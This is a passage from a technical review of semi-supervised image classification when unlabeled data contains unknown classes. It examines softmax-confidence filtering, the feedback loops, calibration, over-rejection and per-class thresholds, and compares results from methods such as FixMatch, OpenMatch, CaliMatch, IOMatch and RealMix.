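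2. "Bird" becomes the pseudo-label, with a target of 1. The other five classes have a target of 0.
3. The network gives the strongly altered copy 0.60 for "bird" and 0.08 for each of the others. The gradient is −0.40 for "bird" and +0.08 for each of the others.
4. The update raises the bird logit and lowers the rest. If each logit moved by exactly its gradient, the score of this copy would rise from 0.60 to 0.71, then to 0.77 and 0.82 over three updates.
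5. The two copies share most of their features, so the score of the weak copy tends to rise as well, and the airplane is more likely to pass in the next round.

The gradient reaches zero only when the probability for "bird" is 1, so the loop does not stop on its own before then. The labeled images do little to counteract this, because they include no airplanes with labels that would contradict "bird".

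In practice, the update changes weights rather than the logits of one image, so it also affects other images. For the last layer, with learning rate $\eta$, training on image $x$ changes the bird logit of another image $x'$ by

$$\Delta z_{\text{bird}}(x') = \eta\,\big(1 - p_{\text{bird}}(x)\big)\; h(x) \cdot h(x')$$

where $h$ is the vector of features. The more the features of the two images overlap, the larger the change. One accepted airplane therefore raises the bird logits of other airplanes, including those that the filter has so far rejected.

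The same loop benefits ID images with correct pseudo-labels, which is why SSL works. Whether the ranking gets better or worse depends on which group's confidence rises faster. OOD images can overtake ID images if they are easier to fit to a single class. That may be why FixMatch ranked vehicles above animals in *SSB*. The model can give all the trucks the same wrong label, while cats and dogs remain hard to separate because they share features.

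UASD's soft targets slow the feedback loop because their gradient, $p_k - q_k$, is zero once the output $p$ matches the target $q$. The confidence score can still rise gradually if later predictions raise the average.

### The effect of sharpening

Sharpening removes this stopping point. When Nair and colleagues sharpen a prediction $p$ into a target $q$ with $T = 0.5$, the gap between any two logits doubles:

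$$\ln\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = 2\,(z_i - z_j)$$

If the network fits the target completely, the next round doubles the gaps again.

Take image B from the first softmax example, whose logits of (1.2, 0.9, 0.7) leave the network close to undecided.

| Rounds of sharpening and fitting | Gaps to the top logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.52 |
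| 2 | 1.2 and 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2.4 and 4.0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4.8 and 8.0 | 0.99 |

After four rounds of sharpening, a nearly undecided image passes a threshold of 0.95, although the network has learned nothing new about it. Confidence rises more slowly in real training because the network fits each target only partly. RealMix also averages the predictions for two altered copies before sharpening, which lowers the target's confidence when the predictions disagree. But confidence still drifts upward unless the top classes are exactly tied. This drift explains why static thresholds became useless for Nair and colleagues.

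### Evidence from semi-supervised training

At the end of training in the six-animal test, Chen and colleagues measured the average confidence of the training targets for the unlabeled images. With Mean Teacher, it was equally high at every share of vehicle classes from 0% to 100%. With weight averaging (SWA) and UASD, it fell as that share grew. In histograms of the confidence scores, UASD separated known from unknown classes better than SWA did.

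With Mean Teacher, a network whose unlabeled images were all vehicles was as confident about them as another network was about unlabeled animals. Still, high average confidence doesn't by itself mean that confidence ranks the images poorly.

Mean Teacher and UASD both average over training, so averaging alone can't explain the difference between the methods. One likely reason is that Mean Teacher's running average favors recent weights, which tend to share the same mistakes, while UASD's equal average of past predictions keeps the score lower for an image whose predicted class changed during training.

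Saito and colleagues measured how well known-class images rank above unknown-class ones with FixMatch, but they used their one-vs-all detector rather than softmax confidence. The table shows how adding FixMatch changed AUROC and classification error on the known classes, with 100 labels per class for the CIFAR datasets and 130 for ImageNet-30.

| Dataset, known / unknown classes | AUROC (%) | Known-class error (%) |
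|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 64.7 → 60.4 | 30.5 → 29.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 27.3 → 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 73.9 → 66.1 | 34.7 → 34.1 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 80.3 → 88.6 | 20.9 → 12.9 |

The easier outliers in ImageNet-30 can't fully explain its gain, because the 55/45 split of CIFAR-100 started at almost the same AUROC and got worse. Classifier accuracy may also matter. FixMatch improved the ranking in the one setting where it also made the classifier much more accurate, perhaps because training there mostly reinforced correct pseudo-labels. With only four settings, this is a guess.

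After FixMatch training, the CIFAR-10 network was also worse at separating known classes from unfamiliar images it had never trained on. AUROC fell from 78.9% to 67.7% for LSUN scenes and from 80.4% to 71.3% for CIFAR-100 photographs, which are larger drops than for the vehicles. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore seem to make the network's features worse at separating unfamiliar images in general. For the ImageNet-30 network, however, AUROC rose from 69.0% to 81.9% for photographs of flowers from another dataset.

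### Is an earlier checkpoint better?

If confidence in OOD images builds up during training, an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) might rank the images better than the final one. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that OOD detection peaked before the end of training in networks trained for 100 epochs on fully labeled data. On CIFAR-10, it peaked around epoch 60. After that, accuracy on known classes kept improving, but the scores of OOD images rose and overlapped more with those of ID images. Most of these measurements used the energy score, which, unlike softmax confidence, depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

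Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline in separation between known and unknown classes to atypical training images, such as a bird in an unusual pose or against a cluttered background. A network learns typical images first. Fitting the atypical ones requires it to associate more varied features with each class, and some OOD images have those features.

They tested this by taking the network from epoch 60 and training it further on small sets of either atypical images, most of which it misclassified, or typical ones. In 12 comparisons across two datasets and two types of network, the AUROC was higher after training on typical images in 11 and equal in one. With 200 CIFAR-10 images, for example, one network reached 82.9% after training on typical images and 81.5% after training on atypical ones. However, training on a few hundred images is an artificial test, and both figures are far below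 the 92% that the same type of network reached with the energy score after ordinary training.

The most relevant results for the softmax score come from their remedy, which fine-tunes a trained network until it forgets the atypical images. They disable a small random share of the weights and measure how far the training loss rises, then fine-tune the intact network to keep its loss near that higher level. The table shows the effect on two CIFAR-10 networks, in percent. "OOD accepted" again means the share of OOD images that pass when 95% of ID images do.

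| Network | AUROC | OOD accepted | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 89.9 → 90.3 | 60.1 → 53.6 | 94.0 → 91.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.1 → 89.9 | 68.3 → 51.6 | 93.9 → 92.0 |

The softmax ranking improved, though only slightly for the DenseNet, and both networks lost about two points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with the energy score, the AUROC stayed at about 76% while accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.6%. So an intermediate stage can be better for detection, but the AUROC does not always show the gain.

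Finding that stage is difficult without known OOD images. Zhu and colleagues tried stopping training where accuracy was highest, but this only raised the DenseNet's AUROC with the energy score from 92.72% to 92.75%. This makes sense if accuracy keeps rising after detection starts to decline.

Earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting OOD images. Zhu and colleagues reply that those studies compared different networks, while their own work compares stages of training in the same network, so both findings can hold. Even between networks, higher accuracy may not always mean better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that across 56 versions of one network trained in different ways, detection first improved as accuracy rose and then got worse.

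Evidence from other settings also suggests that OOD detection can get worse late in training. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) trained classifiers on partly wrong labels and found that early stopping improved OOD detection for almost all the methods it compared. This is probably the closest parallel to SSL, where some pseudo-labels are wrong, although the wrong labels in that study don't depend on the network's own predictions. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 63% after 50 epochs and 55% at the end of training, but for a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is instead of assigning it to a class.

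Small differences between checkpoints may also be due to chance. *GROOD* (2023) reports that AUROC can vary sharply late in training even when the test error is stable. The variation in its CIFAR-100 results is fairly small, though, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.1 points over the last 15 epochs for the detectors listed.

None of these studies tracked how well softmax confidence ranks known-class images above unknown-class ones during semi-supervised training on data that contains both. The feedback loop is a reason to expect the ranking to get worse during such training, at least when it starts out poor. But a very early network has learned little from its labels, so the best checkpoint for filtering may not be an early one.

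### Calibration as a remedy

If overconfidence drives the loop, calibrating the network during training should weaken the loop. Bae, Kim and Do (2025) base *CaliMatch* on this idea. They point out that calibrating a finished network is too late for SSL, because inflated scores have already caused it to train on wrong pseudo-labels.

CaliMatch builds on OpenMatch, so it has an ordinary softmax classifier and a one-vs-all detector, and it calibrates both. For the classifier, it works as follows:

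1. At every epoch, the method sorts held-out labeled images into bins by their softmax score and computes the accuracy $\gamma$ in each bin.
2. It looks up the bin for each labeled training image. An extra loss then uses $\gamma$ as the target for the true class and divides the remaining $1 - \gamma$ equally among the other classes.
3. The network learns a temperature for its logits together with its weights, which helps it fit these softer targets.
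4. The filter accepts an unlabeled image if its rescaled softmax score exceeds 0.95 and a combined score from the classifier and detector exceeds 0.5.

Suppose the network gives a labeled bird image a score of 0.97, but only 85% of the held-out images in the same confidence bin are classified correctly. With six classes, the target becomes 0.85 for "bird" and 0.03 for each of the others. The gradient for the bird logit is $0.97 - 0.85 = +0.12$, so the extra loss pushes the score down. The ordinary loss on the labeled images still pushes it up, and the learned temperature helps reconcile the two losses.

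Bae and colleagues measure calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over 15 bins, weighted by the number of images in each. An error of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. They measure detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of rejected images that are OOD with the share of OOD images that the detector rejects. The table compares OpenMatch with CaliMatch when 60% of the unlabeled images are OOD.

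| Dataset | Classifier calibration error | Detector calibration error | Detector F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.026 → 0.006 | 0.105 → 0.036 | 0.858 → 0.889 | 95.7 → 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.115 → 0.029 | 0.126 → 0.064 | 0.881 → 0.883 | 86.2 → 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.256 → 0.025 | 0.338 → 0.114 | 0.696 → 0.687 | 65.7 → 68.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.413 → 0.233 | 0.396 → 0.238 | 0.688 → 0.691 | 44.0 → 44.7 |

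Calibration improved greatly on all four datasets, and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Detection hardly changed except on SVHN, where the gain in F1 score was only slightly larger than the variation of 0.028 between runs. The F1 scores of about 0.69 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are only slightly better than the 0.67 a detector would get by rejecting every image, since half of the test images come from unknown classes.

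Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from better pseudo-labels for known classes. On CIFAR-10, calibrating only the classifier gave 87.6% accuracy, the same as the full method. Calibrating only the detector gave the best F1 score, 0.909, but lower accuracy, 86.5%.

Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They show that wrong choices by the filter distort the gradient by at most an amount proportional to their share $\varepsilon$, and that

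$$\varepsilon \le 1 - \min(\tau_1, \tau_2) + \eta$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the thresholds for the detector and the classifier, and $\eta$ is the calibration error. Better calibration does lower this bound. With their thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, however, it still allows half of the choices to be wrong when the calibration is perfect. The argument also assumes that the scores are calibrated on the unlabeled images, while the method can check them only on labeled ones.

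### When does calibration change the ranking?

Some calibration methods replace each score $s$ with a new value $g(s)$, where $g$ always increases with $s$. This can't change the order of the images, so the AUROC stays the same. For any threshold $\tau$, $g(s) > g(\tau)$ exactly when $s > \tau$. If the threshold stays at 0.95 and calibration lowers a score of 0.97 to 0.95, the effect is the same as raising the original threshold to 0.97. That may improve training, but choosing a better threshold would have the same effect without calibration.

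Temperature scaling is a partial exception, since it can reorder some images when there are three or more classes.

Calibration during training can alter the ranking much more because it changes the network's weights, and with them the features and the choice of unlabeled images for the next update. It doesn't always improve detection. When Bae and colleagues applied three other calibration methods to OpenMatch's classifier alone on CIFAR-10, all three lowered the classifier's calibration error, from 0.115 to between 0.082 and 0.095, but the detector's F1 score fell from 0.881 to between 0.829 and 0.866. They report no AUROC, so it is unclear how much of this decline comes from a worse ranking and how much from a threshold that no longer suits the scores.

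The same uncertainty affects their result for FixMatch. Using FixMatch's softmax score to detect unknown classes on CIFAR-10 gave an F1 score of only 0.14, lower than the 0.57 from rejecting every image. If they kept their usual cutoff of 0.5, the F1 score was probably low mainly because few images of any kind scored below the cutoff. Yet FixMatch was slightly better calibrated on the known classes than the supervised baseline, with a calibration error of 0.116 against 0.121.

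Good calibration on known classes therefore reveals little about unknown ones. For an unlabeled image with score $s$, the probability that its pseudo-label is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = P(\text{ID} \mid s) \cdot P(\text{right} \mid s, \text{ID})$$

Calibration on labeled images can correct only the last factor. If 95% of ID images with a score of 0.95 have the right label, but a third of the unlabeled images with that score are OOD, only 63% of the pseudo-labels at that score are right. A held-out set of known classes can't be used to detect this problem because it contains no OOD images.

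## What happens when labels are few or known-class images are hard?

A low softmax score can mean that an image belongs to no known class, or that it belongs to a known class the network hasn't learned yet. In both cases no logit is much larger than the others, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. A filter that discards low-scoring images therefore also discards some known-class images. Discarding many of them is called over-rejection.

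### One threshold, three kinds of image

Take the six-animal classifier early in training, and give it 1,000 unlabeled images each of frogs, cats and trucks. Frogs are easy for it, but it still confuses cats with dogs. Suppose a threshold of 0.95 has this effect:

| Images | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs (known, easy) | 800 | 200 |
| Cats (known, hard) | 50 | 950 |
| Trucks (unknown) | 50 | 950 |

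The filter rejects 95% of the cats, even though 94% of the 900 images it accepts are ID. A rejected image is as likely to be a cat as a truck. If cats and trucks have the same distribution of scores, lowering the threshold lets in as many trucks as cats.

The cats then fall further behind. The last layer adds a bias to the cat logit, and the gradient for this bias is the probability of "cat" minus its target, summed over the accepted images. Suppose the strongly altered copies of the frogs get an average of 0.05 for "cat", and those of the cats get 0.60. Leaving out the trucks, the sum is

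$$800 \times 0.05 - 50 \times (1 - 0.60) = 40 - 20 = +20$$

Because the sum is positive, the cat bias falls, the cats' scores drop, and fewer of them pass the filter in the next round. If the filter had accepted all 1,000 cats with correct pseudo-labels, the sum would have been −360 and the bias would have risen. The labeled images push the bias back up, but their gradient becomes small once the network fits the few labeled cats, which happens soon.

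However, rejecting a hard image is sometimes right because its pseudo-label may be wrong. *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* compares the gradients of unlabeled images with the direction that true labels would give. The gradients of OOD images were mostly at right angles to that direction and so acted like noise, while those of misclassified hard ID images often pointed against it. If cats and dogs are known classes and trucks are not, a cat pseudo-labeled "dog" can therefore harm training more than a truck. A filter should keep only the hard images whose pseudo-labels are right.

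### How many known-class images do filters lose?

In *SSB*, Fan and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 with animals as the known classes and 25 labels per class. A one-vs-all detector with its usual cutoff kept only 0.47% of the unlabeled animals, about 140 of nearly 30,000, which was fewer than the 150 labeled images. Although 95% of the accepted images were animals, the classifier reached only 47.2% accuracy. It reached 91.7% with SSB's softmax threshold, which accepted nearly all the animals and nearly all the vehicles.

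They then adjusted the detector's cutoff until it kept 94% of the animals, and accuracy rose to 86.5%. So most of the loss came from a badly placed cutoff, at least on the one data split they used. But choosing the better cutoff required knowing the unlabeled images' true classes, which are unavailable in practice.

The failure can also be sudden. With 50 labels per class, OpenMatch was about as accurate as SSB. With 25, its accuracy fell to 54.9%, while SSB's stayed at 91.7%.

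Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *IOMatch*, conclude that "a bad detector is worse than no detector at all", and they blame the order of training. OpenMatch first trains its detector and then gives FixMatch only the images that the detector accepts. If the detector wrongly excludes an image of an animal at the start, the network never trains on the image that could have corrected the mistake.

Their best evidence comes from a control without OOD images. The table shows accuracy (%) on 50 known CIFAR-100 classes, with and without images of the other 50 classes in the unlabeled set.

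| Method | 4 labels per class, with OOD | 4 labels, without | 25 labels, with OOD | 25 labels, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 43.9 | 45.6 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| OpenMatch | 37.6 | 39.2 | 66.5 | 67.8 |

When the unlabeled set contains no OOD images, every rejection by the detector is a mistake. In that setting, OpenMatch's accuracy was 6.5 points below FixMatch's with four labels and 4.9 points below with 25. Adding OOD images lowered FixMatch's accuracy by only 1.7 and 3.8 points, so the detector seems to have done more harm than the images it was supposed to remove. Rejection may not explain the whole gap, because OpenMatch also adds other losses. The figures also appear to come from single runs, and FixMatch's accuracy with four labels had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs.

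A second test shows how extreme the rejection was. It measures average accuracy over seven classes, the six CIFAR-10 animals and "unknown". With four labels per class, OpenMatch scored 14.4%. A detector that calls every image unknown would score 14.3%, or 1/7, because it would get all the unknown images right and all the animals wrong.

UASD, the only plain softmax filter among the OOD-filtering methods in this comparison, scored 17.1%. When its classifier had to choose among the six animal classes, it identified 35.3% of the animals correctly, so UASD would have scored 30.2% by accepting every image. Rejecting about four fifths of the images at random would have reduced that score to 17.1%. Strict softmax filters therefore probably also reject too many images.

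### The comparison by Kong and colleagues

According to *Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the problem arises because most filters rely on training with labeled images to make the network confident about unseen images of the same classes but not about OOD images. With very few labels, the network is unsure about both, so the detector treats most of the unlabeled set as outliers.

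They compared their own method, DAC, with others on test images from known classes, using the same network, data splits and random seeds for every method within each setting. For CIFAR-10, they used the usual split, with animals as known classes and vehicles as unknown ones. CIFAR-100 had 50 known and 50 unknown classes, and ImageNet-30 had 20 known and 10 unknown. Labeling 1% of ImageNet-30 gives 13 labels per class, and labeling 5% gives 65. The table shows mean accuracy over three runs, in percent.

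| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 labels per class | 10 | 25 | CIFAR-100, 5 | 10 | 25 | ImageNet-30, 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 26.8 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 35.2 | 45.1 | 30.1 | 55.8 |
| FixMatch | 85.6 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 87.7 |
| MTCF | 42.3 | 47.9 | 67.5 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 56.9 | 48.2 | 81.6 |
| OpenMatch | 47.3 | 53.7 | 61.8 | 52.4 | 54.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 63.5 |
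| SSB | 76.3 | 77.8 | 90.6 | 42.4 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 85.2 |
| IOMatch | 90.1 | 91.1 | 93.4 | 56.5 | 64.1 | 69.9 | 83.9 | 91.3 |
| DAC | 89.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 57.0 | 65.4 | 71.1 | 84.4 | 92.1 |

More labels usually narrow the gaps between FixMatch and both OpenMatch and SSB, but not always. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch led OpenMatch by 38 points and SSB by 9 with five labels per class, and by 31 and 2 points with 25. On ImageNet-30, its lead over SSB fell from 18 points to 2.5 as labels increased, but its lead over OpenMatch grew from 17 to 24. On CIFAR-100, OpenMatch was slightly ahead of FixMatch with five labels per class and slightly behind with 25.

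IOMatch does well because a rejected image can still contribute to training. It multiplies each class's softmax probability by a one-vs-all probability and assigns the remaining probability to an extra "unknown" class. Suppose a difficult cat image gets softmax probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and one-vs-all probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. The new target is 0.56 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.36 for "unknown". FixMatch would reject this image at a threshold of 0.95, but IOMatch uses it to train an additional classifier because 0.56 exceeds its threshold of 0.5.

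The table provides little evidence about softmax confidence as a score. Of FixMatch, OpenMatch and MTCF, only FixMatch, the baseline that takes no account of outliers, is a plain softmax filter. The results do support the argument that losing known-class images hurts performance. But over-rejection by a detector can't explain SSB's deficits, because SSB does not use its detector to choose the classifier's training images. Each figure is the best result over all epochs, so the table would not show a decline late in training.

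Kong and colleagues left out UASD, saying it does worse than training on labels alone. This seems to conflict with the results of Li, Qi and colleagues, who report 56.4% for UASD on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, far above the 34.5% for labels only in the table. UASD is still well below FixMatch's 92.9% in the same test, but the filter is probably not the main reason, since MixMatch, which doesn't filter, reached only 63.1%.

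FixMatch probably avoids over-rejection because its scores drift upward during training, so few images of any kind stay below the threshold.

### Rare classes and unfamiliar styles

A known class can also have too few labels or be rare in the unlabeled set. Suppose the unlabeled set contains 5,000 dogs and 50 otters, both known classes. The threshold accepts 80% of each, plus 100 OOD images that the network classifies as dogs and 100 that it classifies as otters. The dog pseudo-labels are then 98% pure, but only 40 of the 140 otter pseudo-labels (29%) are correct. Overall purity is still 95%, so it doesn't reveal the low purity for otters.

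A stricter threshold would remove some of the images mistaken for otters, but it might also remove most of the real otters. Fan and colleagues expect *SSB* to struggle to distinguish rare known classes from OOD images for lack of data, though they did not test this. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) makes the broader point that SSL methods designed for balanced classes fail on realistic data in which a few classes dominate.

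Known-class images can also score low because they come from a different camera or have a different style. The shift toward a constant default that Kang and colleagues measured should help reject trucks, but it also lowers the scores of drawings of dogs. Suppose a hospital labels x-rays from one scanner and collects unlabeled ones from a second. A softmax filter might remove most of the second scanner's images, even though they show the same diseases, and the network would then learn little about that scanner.

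Kong and colleagues tested a combination of these difficulties on Semi-iNat-2021, a collection of species photographs with 9,721 labeled images of 810 species and 313,248 unlabeled images. The classes are unbalanced, the labeled and unlabeled images differ in appearance, and many species are unknown. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

| Method | From scratch | Pretrained without labels |
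|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 12.1 | 16.2 |
| FixMatch | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| OpenMatch | 12.2 | 16.9 |
| IOMatch | 14.5 | 21.0 |
| DAC | 17.7 | 22.9 |

OpenMatch gained almost nothing from more than 300,000 unlabeled images, which is consistent with it rejecting too many known-class images. But the dataset combines three difficulties, so the results don't show how much each one contributed to the poor performance.

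### A separate threshold for each class

If one threshold is too strict for cats, an obvious remedy is to lower it for cats alone. *FlexMatch* (2021) does this by counting, for each class $c$, the unlabeled images that the network assigns to that class with a score above the ordinary threshold $\tau$. In the simplest form, if $\sigma(c)$ is this count, the threshold for the class is

$$\tau_c = \tau \cdot \frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_j \sigma(j)}$$

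A class with few confident predictions gets a lower threshold, and all thresholds approach $\tau$ as the network learns every class. The method counts predictions that the network already makes, so it needs no extra passes.

*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) points out that this assumes the classes are equally common and that few confident predictions mean a class is hard to learn. OOD images undermine both assumptions. In the frog and cat example, suppose the network labels the 50 accepted trucks as frogs. The counts are then 850 for "frog" and 50 for "cat", and the threshold for "cat" falls to $0.95 \times 50/850 \approx 0.06$. With six classes, an image's highest softmax score is at least 1/6, so every image that the network calls a cat now passes, including trucks.

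Li, Qi and colleagues compare methods including FlexMatch and FreeMatch, both of which use thresholds that adapt to each class. The values are mean accuracies on known classes, in percent.

| Dataset, known / unknown classes | Labels per class | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 4 | 81.6 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 4 | 46.3 | 37.9 | 45.2 |
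| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 4 | 48.9 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 4 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 47.3 |

On CIFAR-100 with four labels, FlexMatch was 8 points behind FixMatch when 80 classes were unknown, 5 points behind when 50 were, and level with it when 20 were. Over the same range, FreeMatch went from slightly behind FixMatch to 4 points ahead. So class-specific thresholds seem to help mainly when there are few OOD images, although the three runs differed widely for some of these averages.

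A related technique, distribution alignment, corrects the predictions instead of the thresholds. It multiplies each class probability by the expected share of that class divided by its average predicted share, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose trucks raise the average prediction for "horse" from 1/6 to 0.30, and the other five classes average 0.14 each. Alignment then lowers a real horse's score from 0.80 to about 0.65. Li, Qi and colleagues found that alignment could reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 and suggest this kind of interference as the reason.

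### Equal numbers of pseudo-labels

Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the uneven pseudo-labels of OOD images as a clue. When they trained a network on labeled animals, its pseudo-labels for unlabeled animals were spread evenly over the six classes, but those for vehicles were concentrated in a few. With ordinary pseudo-labeling, the imbalance grew until almost all vehicles, along with many animals from the other five classes, were assigned to one class.

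Their re-balanced pseudo-labeling works in three steps:

1. Count the images that pass the threshold for each class.
2. Take the smallest count, $N$.
3. For every class, keep only the $N$ images with the highest probability for that class.

In the example, if "cat" has the smallest count, $N$ is 50. The method keeps the 50 most confident images labeled "frog" and drops the other 800, including all the trucks if they score lower. This removes OOD images without using a lower threshold for cats, but it throws away at least 750 real frog images. If no image passes for one class, $N$ is zero and the method accepts nothing.

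Han and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance with very scarce labels. The mismatch proportion is the share of unlabeled images that are OOD, and the values are accuracies in percent. Training on the labeled images alone gave 76.2%.

| Method | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labeling | 78.2 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
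| Re-balanced | 78.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 75.4 |

Re-balancing raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points at every proportion, but at 75% and 100% accuracy was still lower than when training on labels alone. The full method also sorts low-scoring images into extra classes, and its accuracy stayed above the baseline at every proportion.

They also tried giving pseudo-labels from common classes less weight instead of discarding them. This gained about half a point at 25% and 50% mismatch and nothing at 75%, and it made training diverge at 100%. They note that such methods become unstable when a class has no pseudo-labels.

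Equal numbers per class are also the wrong target if the known classes are unequal in size in the unlabeled set. In the otter example, the rarest class would limit how many dogs the network could learn from. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) treats the class shares in the unlabeled set as unknown and considers even the case where the classes with the most labels have the fewest unlabeled images.

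### Weighting images instead of rejecting them

Soft weighting lets doubtful images count a little. In *Diversify and Conquer*, Otsu's rule sets a cutoff $\tau_{\text{open}}$ on a score $s$ that measures how well several classifiers agree. An image gets the weight

$$\omega = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \ge \tau_{\text{open}} \\ (s/\tau_{\text{open}})^{1.5} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a cutoff of 0.6, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give weights of 0.76, 0.35 and 0.07, so a hard-to-classify cat image that scores just below the cutoff keeps most of its influence. An exponent of 0 would give every image full weight, and a very large one would in effect reject every image below the cutoff. On CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class, intermediate exponents gave higher accuracy than rejection. Adding soft weighting to the otherwise complete method raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.4% in that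 setting, and from 82.3% to 84.4% on ImageNet-30 with 1% of the labels.

The method still multiplies this weight by FixMatch's ordinary filter, so a cat image with a softmax score of 0.70 contributes nothing to the pseudo-label loss, no matter how well the classifiers agree. Small weights can also add up when OOD images dominate. For example, 9,000 OOD images with a weight of 0.07 each count as much as 630 with full weight.

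Gradient rectification, the remedy in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, doesn't require a decision about each image. If the gradient of the unlabeled loss, $g_u$, points partly against that of the labeled loss, $g_s$, the method removes the opposing part:

$$\tilde{g}_u = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s \qquad \text{if } g_u \cdot g_s < 0$$

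For example, if $g_s = (1, 0)$ and $g_u = (-0.5, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(0, 1)$. This limits the damage from hard images with wrong pseudo-labels, but it lets through the gradients of OOD images, which are mostly perpendicular to $g_s$. The correction is also less reliable when $g_s$ comes from a small batch of labeled images, because $g_s$ is then noisy.

In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues addressed class mismatch and imbalance together. Their labeled sets are balanced. In their CIFAR ablations, the most common unlabeled class has 100 times as many images as the rarest, and the unlabeled set also contains unknown classes. Their method spreads the known classes evenly around a central point in feature space, pulls images toward the average features of their class, and moves the most uncertain images toward the center. It also gives some images up to twice the normal weight.

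The weight compares the direction from a class's average features to the image with the direction from the average of the class's labeled images to the average of its labeled and pseudo-labeled images together. Yuan and colleagues argue that this favors rare classes because their average shifts more when pseudo-labeled images are added. But the formula uses the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which doesn't depend on the size of the shift, so any preference for rare classes must come from the directions themselves.

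Weighting helped, but less than arranging the features did. On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, weighting raised accuracy from 38.2% to 40.3%. Pulling images toward their class averages raised it to 50.8%, spreading the classes evenly raised it to 54.3%, and handling unknown classes raised it to 56.9%. In a separate ablation, the two feature components together raised accuracy on rare classes from 33% to 64%.

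Across five datasets with 10 or 25 labels per class, the method was significantly better than OpenMatch in nine of ten comparisons, but better than FixMatch in only three. The other comparisons showed no significant difference, though with three runs each, the tests could easily have missed a modest improvement.

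## Does filtering by softmax score improve the final classifier?

The clearest way to test a filter is to train the same method with and without it and compare both results with the supervised baseline. If accuracy is higher with the filter, the filter has removed some harmful images. But the unlabeled images were worth using only if the filtered result also beats the baseline. Few studies make both comparisons cleanly, because most methods combine the filter with other changes that can raise accuracy on their own.

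### RealMix

Nair and colleagues report that a softmax filter greatly reduced RealMix's error. In the six-animal test at 75% mismatch, RealMix had an error of 22.70% without the filter and 16.99% when it rejected the least confident 60% of each batch. The supervised baseline had an error of 20.32%, so RealMix beat it only with the filter.

The benefit depends on rejecting about the right share of images. With $\gamma = 0.3$ instead of 0.60, the error was 20.73%, slightly worse than the baseline. Halving the rejection rate lost about two thirds of the benefit. A loss is expected, because even a perfect ranking would then leave 45 vehicles among every 70 accepted images. Nair and colleagues could choose 0.60 because they knew the extent of the mismatch.

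The next table compares RealMix with MixMatch, the method it extends, which has no filter. The values are test errors in percent.

| Mismatch | MixMatch | RealMix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.75 | 16.41 |
| 25% | 18.14 | 16.60 |
| 50% | 21.01 | 16.51 |
| 75% | 21.07 | 16.99 |
| 100% | 22.08 | 17.62 |

In the last row, at 100% mismatch, the unlabeled set contains only vehicles, so there are no ID images to select. RealMix still beats the baseline by 2.7 points, about two thirds of its best gain, which is 3.9 points when the unlabeled set contains only animals. Good selection therefore cannot explain the 2.7-point gain.

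Nair and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their targets. In a blend of 70% truck and 30% labeled dog, 30% of the target is the correct label "dog", so the blend is still slightly in-distribution. Blends that are mostly dog, with a faint truck in the background, may also make the network less sensitive to irrelevant detail.

A later ablation in *Fix-A-Step* (Huang, Sidhom and colleagues, 2022) supports this. Adding MixUp of this kind to five SSL methods raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.6 points when all the unlabeled images were vehicles. Some of the gain may come from blending labeled images with one another, which the ablation does not separate from blending them with vehicles.

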